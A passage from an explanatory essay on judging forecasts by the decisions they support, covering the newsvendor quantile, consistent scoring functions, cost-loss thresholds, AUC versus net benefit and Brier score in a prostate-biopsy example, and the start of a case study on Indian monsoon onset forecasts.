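The stallholder doesn't care about forecast errors as such, only about how many programmes to print. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning and can't return the leftovers. Let $c$ be the cost of ordering one unit and $p$ the cost of each sale lost because the stock ran out. If the stall orders $q$ units and demand is $D$, its expected cost is

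$$C(q) = c\,q + p\,\mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,\,0)]$$

One more programme costs $c$ whatever happens. It saves $p$ if demand is greater than $q$, which has probability $1-F(q)$. The slope of the cost is therefore

$$C'(q) = c - p\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)$$

When $q$ is small, an extra unit will almost certainly sell, so as long as $c$ is less than $p$ the slope is negative and ordering more saves money. As $q$ grows, the chance of selling one more unit falls, and the slope rises. The cost is lowest where the slope reaches zero:

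$$p\,\bigl(1-F(q^*)\bigr) = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(q^*) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

The stall should order the $(p-c)/p$ quantile of demand, or nothing if $c$ is greater than $p$. Compared with an order that exactly matches demand, each programme too many wastes $c$, and each one too few forgoes a profit of $p-c$. Putting $o=c$ and $u=p-c$ into the earlier formula for asymmetric costs therefore gives the same quantile.

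Suppose a programme costs $1 to print and sells for $10. Then $(p-c)/p$ is 0.9, and the stall should order 279. The table compares the four candidate numbers as forecasts and as orders. The third measure is the square root of the average squared error, so its unit is programmes.

| Number given | Average percentage error | Average absolute error | Root mean squared error | Expected cost of ordering that many |
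|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 58% | 92 | 155 | $937 |
| 100 | 79% | 79 | 136 | $685 |
| 138 | 115% | 86 | 130 | $565 |
| 279 | 290% | 172 | 192 | $434 |

Of the four forecasts, 279 leads to the cheapest order, even though it is the worst on every accuracy measure and is too high nine times out of ten. The stall will throw away 157 programmes on average, but ordering 279 is still cheapest because a wasted programme costs $1 and a missed customer costs $9 in profit. Ordering the number with the best percentage error costs more than twice as much.

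Sometimes the cautious choice is a low order. If the stall sold sandwiches that cost $8 to make and sold for $10, it should make only 51, the 20% quantile of the same demand. At a price of $10, ordering the mean would be right only if each item cost about $3.45.

### Losses that a decision creates

The stall's costs gave it a loss function without anyone having to pick one. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, studied this in general, asking how a decision maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints combine to produce the loss by which that person should judge forecasts. With $L(a,y)$ as before and $a^*(\hat y)$ for the best action when the outcome is certain to be $\hat y$, a decision creates the loss

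$$\ell(\hat y, y) = L\bigl(a^*(\hat y),\,y\bigr) - L\bigl(a^*(y),\,y\bigr)$$

This is the decision loss from the first section, now used to judge a forecast of any quantity. It has a desirable property, which is that someone who knows the outcome for certain can never do better than to forecast it. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) observe this of losses derived this way in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*.

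The loss can also depend on the actual value of the quantity being forecast. For the stall, it depends only on the size and direction of the error, since printing 20 programmes too many wastes $20 whether demand is 50 or 500. For the driver choosing between two roads, a forecast of the side road's time that is 0.4 hours too high makes no difference when that road takes 1.9 hours, but loses the driver 0.1 hours when it takes 0.9. Granger and Machina call losses of this kind "location-dependent" and consider them more realistic than the usual ones. They also found that squared error is the right loss only for someone with very restrictive and rather implausible preferences, and they reject the common defense that it is a good local approximation to whatever the true loss is.

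The shape of the loss can also differ greatly from squared error, which penalizes small errors lightly and large ones heavily. Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, worked out the economic loss from mispredicting how often people will click on an advertisement. Under their loss, small errors carry a significant penalty and large ones only a slightly larger one. They add that using this loss can make the auctions more efficient when the model is misspecified, but that the gain is likely to be small. Since a mismatched loss can do little damage, it is worth estimating that damage, as in the table above, before rebuilding a model to remove the mismatch.

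### Saying which number is wanted

Someone who asks for "a forecast" of programme sales has not said which of the four numbers they want. Gneiting argues that requesting an unspecified point forecast and then evaluating it with some error measure is not meaningful, and that the person asking must specify what they want in advance. They can announce the *scoring function*, the formula that will turn each forecast and outcome into a penalty, and let the forecaster work out the best number to report. Or they can name a *functional*, a feature of the distribution such as its mean or its 90% quantile, and score the forecasts with a function that suits it.

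A scoring function $S$ suits a functional, or is *consistent* for it, if reporting the functional gives the lowest expected score under every distribution the forecaster might believe. In symbols, if $t$ is the value of the functional and $x$ is any other report,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(t,y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(x,y)]$$

As derived above, squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Percentage error is consistent for neither, so a manager who asks for average demand but evaluates the answers by percentage error rewards forecasters for reporting a number other than the average.

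Some functionals have no consistent scoring function. Gneiting's main example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the losses beyond a chosen quantile. For the stall, the equivalent would be average demand on the busiest tenth of occasions. A forecaster can compute this average, but no formula that scores it alone against actual demand will reliably give better scores to forecasters who report it honestly.

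Naming the functional may not be enough when forecasts are imperfect, because many scoring functions are consistent for the mean. Suppose demand is 10 on a quiet day and 100 on a busy one. One forecaster says 20 and 100, and another says 10 and 115. The first has the lower total squared error, 100 against 225. But the function $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio of outcome $y$ to forecast $x$, is also consistent for the mean, and it gives the second forecaster the lower total, 0.01 against 0.19. Both functions would rank a perfect forecaster first, but they penalize mistakes differently. Patton, an economist at Duke University, makes this argument in response to Gneiting and concludes that whoever requests a forecast should state the exact loss function, because real models are misspecified and learn from limited data. Likewise, a request for the mean would not have settled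 which of the snowbound driver's two lines was better.

When nobody states the penalty for errors, people seem to assume one. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of how people make and judge single-number predictions. In one, about 250 online participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then predicted the number for the next flower. The mean was 3.2, the median was 4 and the *mode*, the most common value, was 5. Dietvorst did not pay participants for accuracy, because any payment rule would have told them which errors to avoid. About 68% answered within half a petal of the mode. In similar studies, 63% predicted close to the mode for the next star rating of a phone charger, and 41% predicted within half a minute of the mode for a flight's departure time.

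These answers seem to reflect a preference more than confusion. In the two studies that included a short numeracy test, participants with higher scores were more likely to predict a mode. When Dietvorst offered the flower predictions ready-made, as the output of three models, 61% of participants chose the model that predicted the mode, 26% the median and 13% the mean. Dietvorst argues that people care most about being exactly right, and that each further unit of error bothers them less than the last. When participants rated how happy they would be with various errors in the flower task, going from a perfect prediction to an error of one petal lowered their rating by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, and no later step lowered it by more than 0.95.

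Most of these tasks had only a handful of possible answers, so people could realistically hope to be exactly right. The flight times covered a wider range and had the lowest share of answers near the mode, so the preference for the mode may be weaker for something like festival demand. But *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019), which tested which summary best explains several sets of forecasts, found that people's survey forecasts of their own income also look most like modes. The US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic output look like means.

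A forecast is therefore easy to misunderstand. For a log-normal quantity the mode equals the −1-median, so the most likely demand at the stall is 53. A stallholder who asks an experienced friend how many programmes will sell may hear "about 50" and take it for the average, which is 138. The stallholder also can't work out what the friend believes from the answer alone. Dietvorst compares this to having one equation with two unknowns, since the number depends on both what the friend believes and which errors the friend minds.

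### When one number is enough

Handing over a single number is safe when the decision depends on the distribution only through that number. The most important case, which includes the driver's two roads, is a cost that is linear in the unknown quantities. If $y$ lists the unknown costs of several activities and $w$ lists how much of each to do, then

$$\mathbb{E}[y^\top w \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]^\top w$$

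Liu points out that this covers many practical problems, including finding shortest routes, matching pairs and picking the top few items from a list. It requires knowing the constraints on $w$ in advance.

The stocking problem breaks this last condition because sales can't exceed demand, which the stall doesn't know when it places the order. A planner who replaced demand with its mean would order 138 programmes and expect to spend $138, with no lost sales. The true expected cost of that plan is $565. The planner's estimate leaves out the cost of turning customers away on busy days because averaging lets quiet days offset busy ones, even though programmes left over from a quiet day can't be sold to those customers.

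The mean can also fail when someone can act again after learning more. Suppose the driver can pay for a live traffic report before choosing a road. A driver who knew only the mean travel times would plan to take the side road regardless and see no value in the report, because its value comes entirely from the spread that the mean leaves out. With the report, the driver could switch to the main road on the one bad day in five, cutting the average trip from 0.9 hours to 0.6.

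For a single product, the right summary is the $(p-c)/p$ quantile rather than the mean. *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025) shows that not every decision has such a number, using an example with two types of customer and three resources to serve them. In a call center version, one kind of specialist can serve only type 1 and another only type 2, while generalists can serve both. A generalist costs 6. Each specialist costs less than 6, and one of each kind costs 9 in total. Turning away a customer costs 30 or 32, depending on the type. Either three customers of type 1 and none of type 2 will call, or the reverse, with equal probability.

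The best plan is to hire three generalists for 18, since they can serve whoever calls. Covering both possibilities with specialists would take three of each type and cost 27. But no forecast of the two demands, treated as certain, leads to hiring a generalist, because specialists are always the cheaper way to serve a known set of customers. If the manager expects three calls of type 1 and none of type 2, the cheapest plan is three type-1 specialists. If the forecast is the mean, 1.5 calls of each type, the cheapest plan is 1.5 specialists of each type, with some working part-time. That plan costs 13.50 in wages, but the manager has to turn away half the customers, whichever type calls, which brings the expected total cost to 60. Generalists are worth their higher wage only because the manager doesn't know who will call, and a point forecast leaves out that uncertainty.

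Er and Liu also give conditions under which a network of customers and resources does have a suitable point forecast, and a method for computing it. This is useful because demands for several products over several periods can move together in many ways, and the data needed to learn the whole distribution grows quickly with the number of products and periods. In one of Er and Liu's experiments, where demand varied over time, a method that planned from samples of past demand needed roughly 20 times as much training data as their corrected point forecast to reach the same cost.

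Where no such number exists, or where the forecaster doesn't know the user's costs, the forecaster has to supply the full distribution. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, thought this was the normal situation, and that conditional means were the best forecasts only in a very limited class of cases. With the distribution, the festival stall can read off 279 for its programmes and 51 for its sandwiches, and the call center can see that it needs generalists. A distribution is harder to check than a number, however, since each day produces only one outcome to compare it with. The standard way to check one is with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the distribution they actually believe.

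## Scoring forecasts by the decisions they support

A single probability fully describes the distribution of an event that either happens or doesn't, such as frost tonight. The user's decision often has only two options as well, to act or do nothing. This simplicity makes it possible to work out exactly which decisions each common evaluation metric suits, and these are often not the decisions people use the forecasts for.

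### When to act on a probability

Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for $1,000, and a frost would destroy $10,000 worth of blossom if the heaters were off. Heating on a mild night is a *false alarm* and wastes $1,000. Leaving the heaters off on a frosty night is a *miss* and costs $9,000 more than heating would have. Let $f$ be the cost of a false alarm, $m$ the cost of a miss and $p$ the probability of frost. The expected decision loss is $(1-p)f$ with the heaters on and $pm$ with them off, so heating is better when

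$$(1-p)\,f < p\,m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{f}{f+m}$$

The fraction on the right is the *decision threshold*. For the grower it is 1,000/(1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. The grower should therefore heat on a night with a 15% chance of frost, even though the heaters will probably be unnecessary.

Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss model*. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Protection costs $C$ whatever the weather, and an unprotected event costs $L$. A false alarm therefore costs $C$, and a miss costs $L-C$ more than protecting would have, so the threshold is $C/L$. The festival stall in the last section followed the same rule, with a threshold of 10% for printing one more programme.

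*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is a standard machine learning reference for the threshold. Two actions and two outcomes give four costs, but Elkan showed that the best decision depends on them only through the threshold. The threshold can vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a purchase earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. The company should therefore refuse a $10 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above 4%.

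Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. Those costs still give the right threshold because they are decision losses, but their sum is not the bank's profit.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and has a 1% chance of causing an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking only for someone whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. This calculation is valid only if the drug reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, which was not true of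 the radiotherapy in the earlier cancer example.

Elkan advised training a model on the data as they are, using it to estimate probabilities, and then applying the threshold to them. A later section compares this with giving more harmful errors extra weight during training.

### Quality and value

A forecast can improve without helping anyone. If a forecaster starts giving a 60% chance of frost on frosty nights instead of 30%, the forecasts are closer to what happened, but the grower would have heated at 30% anyway. Going from 8% to 12% on those nights is a much smaller improvement, but it saves the grower $9,000 each time because it leads the grower to heat.

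*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a weather forecast good. *Consistency*, which proper scoring rules encourage, is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. *Quality* is agreement between forecasts and what happened. *Value* is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecasts. Murphy added that value does not rise in proportion to quality, and may even fall as quality rises if one ignores that quality has several aspects. Most evaluation metrics measure quality, so anyone who relies on one is hoping that better scores will also mean more useful forecasts.

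### A thousand patients

Vickers and colleagues use the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. Only about a tenth of them have the high-grade kind that benefits from early treatment, and finding it requires a biopsy, which is invasive and painful. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a decision threshold of 10%, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

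Suppose a hospital has 1,000 of these patients, 100 of whom have high-grade cancer, and can choose between two models. The numbers are made up.

| Group | Patients | Cancers | Share with cancer | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, high risk | 140 | 50 | 36% | 18% |
| Model A, medium risk | 220 | 40 | 18% | 9% |
| Model A, low risk | 640 | 10 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Model B, high risk | 400 | 85 | 21% | 21% |
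| Model B, low risk | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Model A sorts the patients more finely than Model B, but its forecasts are half what they should be. Model B is well calibrated.

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, usually with the event predicted whenever its probability is above 50%. Neither model gives a probability that high, so both predict that nobody has cancer, and both are 90% accurate. Lowering the cutoff to the doctor's 10% reduces accuracy to 86% for model A and 67% for model B, because an unnecessary biopsy lowers accuracy as much as a missed cancer does. Accuracy is the right metric only when the two errors are equally bad, which means a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues point out that applying it to criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

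The AUC, introduced earlier as a measure of how well a model tells patients apart, is the area under the *ROC curve*. The curve plots the share of cancers a model catches against the share of healthy patients it flags, as the cutoff falls from 100% to 0. Model A has an AUC of 0.83 and model B has 0.75. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every forecast by ten, which would leave the AUC unchanged. But a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would decline the biopsy.

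Only the ranking of patients matters when the number of biopsies is fixed. If the hospital could do exactly 140, it would find 50 cancers by choosing the patients with model A's highest forecasts and about 30 by using model B's, so the model with the higher AUC would be the better choice. But the hospital has no quota, and each patient should have a biopsy if their risk is high enough, however many others qualify.

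The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that the AUC of a calibrated model is also based on an average of decision losses, but that the thresholds in the average are the model's own forecasts. Comparing models by AUC therefore weighs the harm of an unnecessary biopsy differently for each model, even though that harm is the same whichever model recommended the biopsy. For model B, 60% of the weight in the average goes to a threshold of 2.5% and 40% to one of 21%. For model A, corrected by doubling its forecasts, the weight falls on thresholds of 1.6%, 18% and 36%.

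*Net benefit* uses the doctor's threshold instead. Let $n$ be the number of patients, $TP$ the number of *true positives* (patients with cancer whom the model sends for a biopsy) and $FP$ the number of *false positives* (patients without cancer whom it sends). At threshold $c$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The last factor is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, which is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%. Nine unnecessary biopsies therefore cancel out one cancer found.

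| Policy | AUC | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.83 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 85 | 315 | 50 |
| Model A, corrected | 0.83 | 90 | 270 | 60 |
| Biopsy everyone | 0.50 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Biopsy no one | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A has the larger AUC but the lower net benefit. Using Model B leads to 35 more cancers found and 225 more unnecessary biopsies. If nine unnecessary biopsies count as much as one cancer found, the extra biopsies offset only 25 of those 35 cancers. Model A does worse because it predicts a 9% risk of cancer for its medium-risk group when the actual rate is 18%, so 40 patients with cancer don't get a biopsy. Doubling Model A's forecasts corrects this and makes it the better model.

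A net benefit of 50 per 1,000 is worth the same as finding 50 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. When the usual practice is to biopsy everyone, Vickers and colleagues suggest expressing net benefit as biopsies avoided. Using model B instead of biopsying everyone is worth the same as doing 450 (50 × 9) fewer unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 patients without missing any cancers.

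*Decision curve analysis*, an article on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes a real case in which Nam and colleagues compared two models for predicting prostate cancer. The first had an AUC of 0.67 and the second 0.61, but the first was somewhat miscalibrated, so the AUCs were not enough to choose between them. Vickers and colleagues add that Nam's team found a model with a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk.

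AUC and net benefit can lead to different conclusions for reasons other than poor calibration. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two yes-or-no tests for a disease that affects 20% of patients. One catches 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of healthy patients, and the other catches 50% and clears 95%. Both have an AUC of 0.725. But if the disease is deadly and the treatment mild, so that the threshold for treatment is 5%, their net benefits are 169 and 98 per 1,000 patients. Treating everyone without testing would achieve 158, which is better than using the second test.

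### Scores as averages over many decisions

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold, but a forecaster may not know the user's threshold or may have many users with different ones. The forecaster can instead average the decision loss over all the thresholds. To make the losses comparable, they are scaled so that the loss from a false alarm and the loss from a miss add up to 1. A user with threshold $c$ then loses $c$ from a false alarm and $1-c$ from a miss.

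Suppose the forecast is $p$ and the event happens. Every user whose threshold is above $p$ did nothing and suffers a miss. If the event doesn't happen, every user whose threshold is below $p$ acted and suffers a false alarm. Giving equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1, the average losses are

$$\text{event: } \int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{no event: } \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

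Averaged across all thresholds, the decision loss for a single case is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of that squared difference over all cases, so it is twice the average decision loss. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two in their main text but include it in the proof in their appendix. The factor doesn't change how models rank.

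*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It comes from the same average if each threshold has a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$:

$$\text{event: } \int_p^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = -\log p \qquad\qquad \text{no event: } \int_0^p \frac{c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = -\log(1-p)$$

Log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, which is why it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, the penalty is infinite under log loss but 1 under the Brier score.

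The statistician M. J. Schervish set out the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), building on work from the 1960s. Any non-negative weighting of thresholds produces a proper scoring rule, and apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events comes from such a weighting. The averages are proper because someone who reports the probability they believe leads each user to the action that looks best given that belief. Reporting any other probability can't lower the expected loss at any threshold, so it can't lower the average either.

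The result also gives a reason for choosing one proper scoring rule over another. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right rule depends on the decisions someone expects to face. The weight on a threshold should reflect how likely a decision with that threshold is and how much would be at stake. The Brier score suits a person who will be offered a bet at a price chosen at random. For the chance that a house will burn down, a rule closer to log loss makes sense, since the owner would pay much more for insurance at a probability of 1% than at 0.01%. Log loss isn't a perfect match, though, because it separates one in a million from one in ten million, and the owner would make the same choices at either probability. For rain, Levinstein thinks most decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below about 50%, so thresholds near the middle should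 get the most weight.

For the 1,000 patients, model A has a slightly lower, and therefore better, Brier score than model B (0.0810 against 0.0816) and a slightly lower log loss (0.270 against 0.277). Model A thus scores better on AUC, Brier score and log loss, but it is still the worse choice for a doctor with a 10% threshold. Both proper scores penalize model A's miscalibration, and correcting it would improve the model's Brier score to 0.0747 and its log loss to 0.247. But they average the penalty over many possible decisions, including ones this doctor will never make.

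Brier scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Predicting the overall rate of 10% for every patient, which meteorologists call a "climatological" baseline, would score 0.09. A *skill score* is the percentage by which a model's Brier score is lower than the baseline's, which is 10% for model A, 9% for model B and 17% for the corrected model.

### Plotting the loss at every threshold

An average can hide the fact that different models are better for different users. The alternative is to plot the results for each threshold separately. Vickers and Elkin introduced a plot of this kind in 2006 under the name *decision curve analysis*. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, together with the curves for treating everyone and for treating no one. The method has become very popular in medicine, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve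 Analysis* counts more than 3,400 search results for it in 2022 alone. These are some points on the curves for the 1,000 patients:

| Decision threshold | Model A | Model B | Model A, corrected | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 68 | 76 | 53 |
| 10% | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 15% | 34 | 29 | 42 | −59 |
| 20% | 0 | 6 | 28 | −125 |

The better of the two original models changes with each row, but the corrected model A is at least as good as model B in every row and at every other threshold.

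Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, say that one forecast *dominates* another if it is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. They propose checking for dominance with a plot they call the Murphy diagram, which shows each forecast's average decision loss at each threshold, so a lower curve is better. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the heights of this curve, so a forecast whose curve is never above another's dominates it, and comparing the two doesn't require choosing a rule. If the curves cross, some proper scoring rules will favor one forecast and some the other.

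Murphy diagrams also work for forecasts of a mean or a quantile. For a mean, the decision is whether to make an investment that costs $\theta$ and will return an unknown amount $y$. The investor goes ahead if the forecast is above $\theta$, and loses $|y-\theta|$ compared with the best choice if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of $\theta$. The driver in the first section has the same decision loss, with travel times in place of returns and $\theta$ equal to the one hour that the main road takes.

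Adding up this loss over every possible $\theta$ gives half the squared error. For example, two hours after the snow stopped, line A forecast 1.8 hours for the side road, but it took 0.6. A driver whose main road took between 0.6 and 1.8 hours would have chosen wrongly and lost the difference between that time and 0.6. These losses add up to 0.72, which is half of 1.2². Line A's lower squared error therefore means that it would serve a population of drivers with a wide range of main-road times better than line B, even though line B was better for the driver in the example.

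### Leaving out implausible thresholds

Assel and colleagues object that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would use. Their example compares two tests for a deadly but easily treated disease. Counting each result as a probability of 0 or 100% gives a Brier score of 0.14 for the test that misses half the cases and 0.41 for the test that misses 5%. Converting the results into realistic probabilities narrows the gap but does not change the order. Assuming that nobody is ill scores 0.20, while assuming that everybody is ill, the safer policy here, scores 0.80.

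They conclude that one should use net benefit. Flores and colleagues agree with the criticism but propose a different solution, which is to average the decision loss only over a plausible range of thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. This turns out to be easy to compute. Write $\tilde p$ for the forecast after moving it to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside, and $\tilde y$ for the outcome treated in the same way. The average decision loss over the range is then

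$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\tilde p)^2 - (y-\tilde y)^2\right]$$

If the thresholds range from 0 to 1, the second term vanishes and half the Brier score remains. With a narrower range the score is still proper, but it doesn't penalize a forecaster for misreporting a probability outside the range. If all users have thresholds between 5% and 20%, it makes no difference whether the forecast is 1% or 3%. When Flores and colleagues reran the example from Assel's team with the restricted score, its rankings closely followed those of net benefit at a 5% threshold.

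They also tried it on a real decision, whether women should take the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, and have suggested thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers compared four models trained on US screening records, one of which they had set up to concentrate on a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, that model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, its score was the best, 18% lower than theirs. Someone choosing by the overall Brier score or log loss would have rejected the most useful model for this decision. This is only one dataset, but the ranking stayed the same when they moved the ends of the range moderately.

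### What machine-learning papers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the metrics reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers reported proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. A larger model confirmed the main pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers.

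These figures don't show how often the choice of metric led someone to pick the wrong model. A paper that compares learning algorithms on standard datasets may not be meant for a particular user, in which case there are no consequences of errors to take into account. The health papers are a greater concern, because their models are meant for patients and the AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right.

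Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a metric based on whether the user can decide each case separately or has to fill a fixed number of places, and whether the threshold or number of places is already known when choosing the model.

| | Separate decisions | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Net benefit | Share of real cases among those selected |
| Uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a plausible range | AUC |

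They consider separate decisions with an uncertain threshold to be the most common situation in practice. Accuracy appears in the table only as the special case of net benefit in which false positives and false negatives are equally harmful.

Replacing accuracy with another popular metric does not necessarily help. The *F score* combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the model flags. Researchers nearly always weight the two equally. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) applied it to a cancer-detection scenario in which a missed cancer could be fatal. The F score was highest for a test with greater specificity (fewer false alarms), while net benefit was highest for the test that missed the fewest cancers.

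### When people disagree about the threshold

A common objection to this approach is that nobody knows how much good or harm each prediction does. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that net benefit goes back to a formula by Peirce, which requires the profit from each true positive and the loss from each false positive, and that neither can be measured in most medical applications. People may also weigh the same outcomes differently. A man with young children may want to find any dangerous cancer early, while an older man may worry more about the biopsy. Prostate cancer patients who agree that survival comes first can still disagree about how bad it would be to live with the side effects of treatment.

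Setting the threshold requires only the ratio of the harm of a false positive to the harm of a false negative, which people can often give even when they can't quantify either harm. A doctor who would do ten biopsies to find one cancer has given that ratio without having to say how bad a missed cancer is. Vickers and colleagues also point out that some threshold is unavoidable. If nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to decide anything. Reporting only accuracy still amounts to using a threshold of 50%, which few doctors would choose for a biopsy.

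The ranking of models can depend on the threshold, as it did for models A and B, so an analyst who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make either model look better. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms of the two errors, before looking at the curves. They argue that no patient or doctor should require a risk above 20% before a prostate biopsy. They warn against noticing that a model does best between 30% and 40% and then concluding that patients should use a threshold in that range.

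If one model has the highest net benefit throughout the range, people who disagree about how bad each kind of error is can still agree on the model. If the curves cross within the range, Vickers and colleagues would usually conclude that the model's benefit is unproven, or that the model is useful only to people with certain preferences. Averaging over the range would identify a best model, but that result is not always meaningful. Between 5% and 20%, the average decision losses of models A and B differ by less than 2%, even though each model is clearly better for some of the doctors. Between 10% and 13%, model B's average loss is clearly lower. In this case the hospital would do better to correct model A's forecasts than to argue about the range.

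A model with the highest net benefit at every threshold may still not be worth using if it is expensive or unpleasant to run. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one cancer if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. Suppose model B needed an invasive procedure that a doctor would perform on at most 50 patients for each cancer found. Its net benefit would fall by 20 per 1,000, to 30 at the 10% threshold, and the hospital should then prefer model A even with its forecasts uncorrected.

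## A worked case from Indian monsoon forecasting

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers text messages forecasting when lasting monsoon rain would reach their area. A team based mainly at the University of Chicago produced the forecasts and explained in its papers how the farmers' decisions shaped the choice of target, metrics and baseline.

The team started with AI weather models that other groups had built for general use. Such a model takes a description of the whole atmosphere, $x(t)$, and predicts what it will look like a short time later, often six hours. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to days or weeks. Developers train the model, $\mathcal{N}$, to make the error of these short steps small across the globe:

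$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x(t+\Delta t) - \mathcal{N}(x(t)) \rVert$$

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual evaluations also focus on large-scale quantities, such as air pressure patterns several kilometers up. A model can do well on these evaluations and still be poor at predicting when the rains will start at a farm in central India.

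### Defining the start of the rains

Much of Indian farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months. Planting just after it starts usually gives a longer growing season and a higher yield, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). But sometimes there is a *false onset*, in which a few wet days are followed by a long dry spell. If a farmer sows on that first rain, the seedlings may die for lack of water, wasting the seed and whatever else the farmer put into the field.

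The best-known monsoon forecast doesn't help with this. The India Meteorological Department predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere.

Vincent Moron and Andrew Robertson had devised a local index for farming. It puts the onset at the first day after April 1 that meets two conditions:

- The day begins a five-day wet spell with at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place.
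- No ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within the next 30 days.

The second condition rules out false onsets but makes the index very hard to forecast. Forecasting an onset five days ahead would require forecasting about 35 days of rainfall, which is at the limit of what weather models can do. Masiwal and colleagues therefore dropped that condition and counted only wet spells after June 2, the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala since 1901. The date cutoff removed about 74% of false onsets.

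The altered index can't detect a true onset in May. That may matter little to farmers, who generally said in the team's focus groups that they did not consider April or May rain to be monsoon rain. The remaining false onsets are a more serious problem. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same models could predict false onsets directly and found some skill in central India, but the models were overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

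### Seven models and one onset a year

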